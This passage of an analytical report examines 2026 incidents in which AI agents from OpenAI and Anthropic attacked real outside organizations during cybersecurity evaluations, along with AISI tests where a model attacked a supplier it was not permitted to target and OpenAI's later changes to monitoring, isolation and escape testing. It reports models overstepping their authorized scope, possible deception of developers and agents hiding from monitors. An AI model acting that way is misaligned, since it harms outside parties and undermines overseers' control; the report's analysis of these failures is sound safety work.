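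Outsiders could not have made the connection because they did not know about the cases. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, according to The Business Times. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents. OpenAI wants its disclosure rules to be a first step towards a common standard, and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

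SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. Developers have to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The July evaluation was designed to test the agents' hacking ability, not to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. But the company could still dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. The drafters evidently had in mind tests that stay inside the laboratory.

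### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made after the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It introduced stronger isolation for programs that models write and separated high-risk work from the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

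OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July it had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. If the agents were in an evaluation, as METR reports, they would have fallen outside both priorities. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It wants an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On that schedule, a pause would come within about an hour of the concern surfacing, whereas the attack ran over three days.

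Meanwhile the Critical threshold became an immediate problem. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Its framework called for a halt to further development at this level, but OpenAI let the Astra work that met its new security rules continue and kept a significant amount of the rest paused. It was writing the safeguards for Critical models about 16 months after it had published the threshold, while already training a model that might reach it.

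OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. These reviews fix a weakness of the older thresholds, which mattered most at release. But a safety case, like any other argument from a list, has trouble with dangers that aren't on the list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it can't rule out unknown risks, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

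### Anthropic's evaluations and the British tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a model for internal use, and the evaluations had been misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

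Cyber was again the right category, and the harm again began inside a test. The cause looks more ordinary than at OpenAI, because somebody had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. The halt set back safety as well as research, since a developer learns less about a model's dangerous abilities while it isn't testing them.

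AISI found related behaviour in a full simulation. In September The Next Web reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on a supplier outside the permitted targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

An ordinary capability test would count these attacks as evidence of skill. More worryingly, the model chose targets it had no permission to attack. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances, such as the tools it can use. They find that company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and a few propensities, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which a model runs. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's list included the capability, its research categories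 partly covered the propensity, and the way out of the test depended on affordances.

OpenAI has since delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. None of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories is about staying within scope, so the company acted on a danger that its main list doesn't name.

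### A failure of listing or of containment

A simpler reading of these incidents is that the lists were right and the containment was bad. Cyber was on the lists, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for it, and the models turned out to be good at it. Similarly, if a dangerous virus escaped from a laboratory, people would look for a failure of containment rather than a gap in the list of dangerous viruses.

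OpenAI's response mostly supports this reading. The company didn't need a new harm category to isolate its computers from the internet or to monitor more of its runs, and both measures work whatever the agents' motive. Good monitoring might have caught the July attack even if each agent had been hard to catch. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of noticing each of 700 agents, it would notice at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%. The true figure would be lower because cooperating agents could all hide in the same way, and the calculation applies only to workloads that are monitored.

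The reading is right about the harm category and most of the remedy, but it goes wrong if it treats containment as separate from listing. The people who design containment have to decide what it should stop, and the frameworks mainly describe thieves. In the SaferAI review, containment means security that keeps criminals and states from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself elsewhere. Companies described this in more detail than other safeguards, and the best of them scored 74%. For safeguards against loss of control, the median score was 6%. A company could have excellent security against theft and still let its agents attack somebody else, because preventing those attacks requires limiting what the agents can do to outside systems, not just protecting the company's own.

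OpenAI's monitoring before July also followed a list, since the company put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest. It had a good reason to be selective. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, so monitoring only a tenth of the activity would reduce the added computing to about 2%. When a safeguard is expensive, a scenario that nobody has written down is likely to go without it.

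OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research system. The escape tests don't depend on guessing why a model would try to get out, so they are a better response to what happened in July than adding another scenario to the list. These measures help much less after a model is released. It then has to read websites, run programs and send messages to be useful to customers, so OpenAI can't protect the public by cutting it off from the internet.
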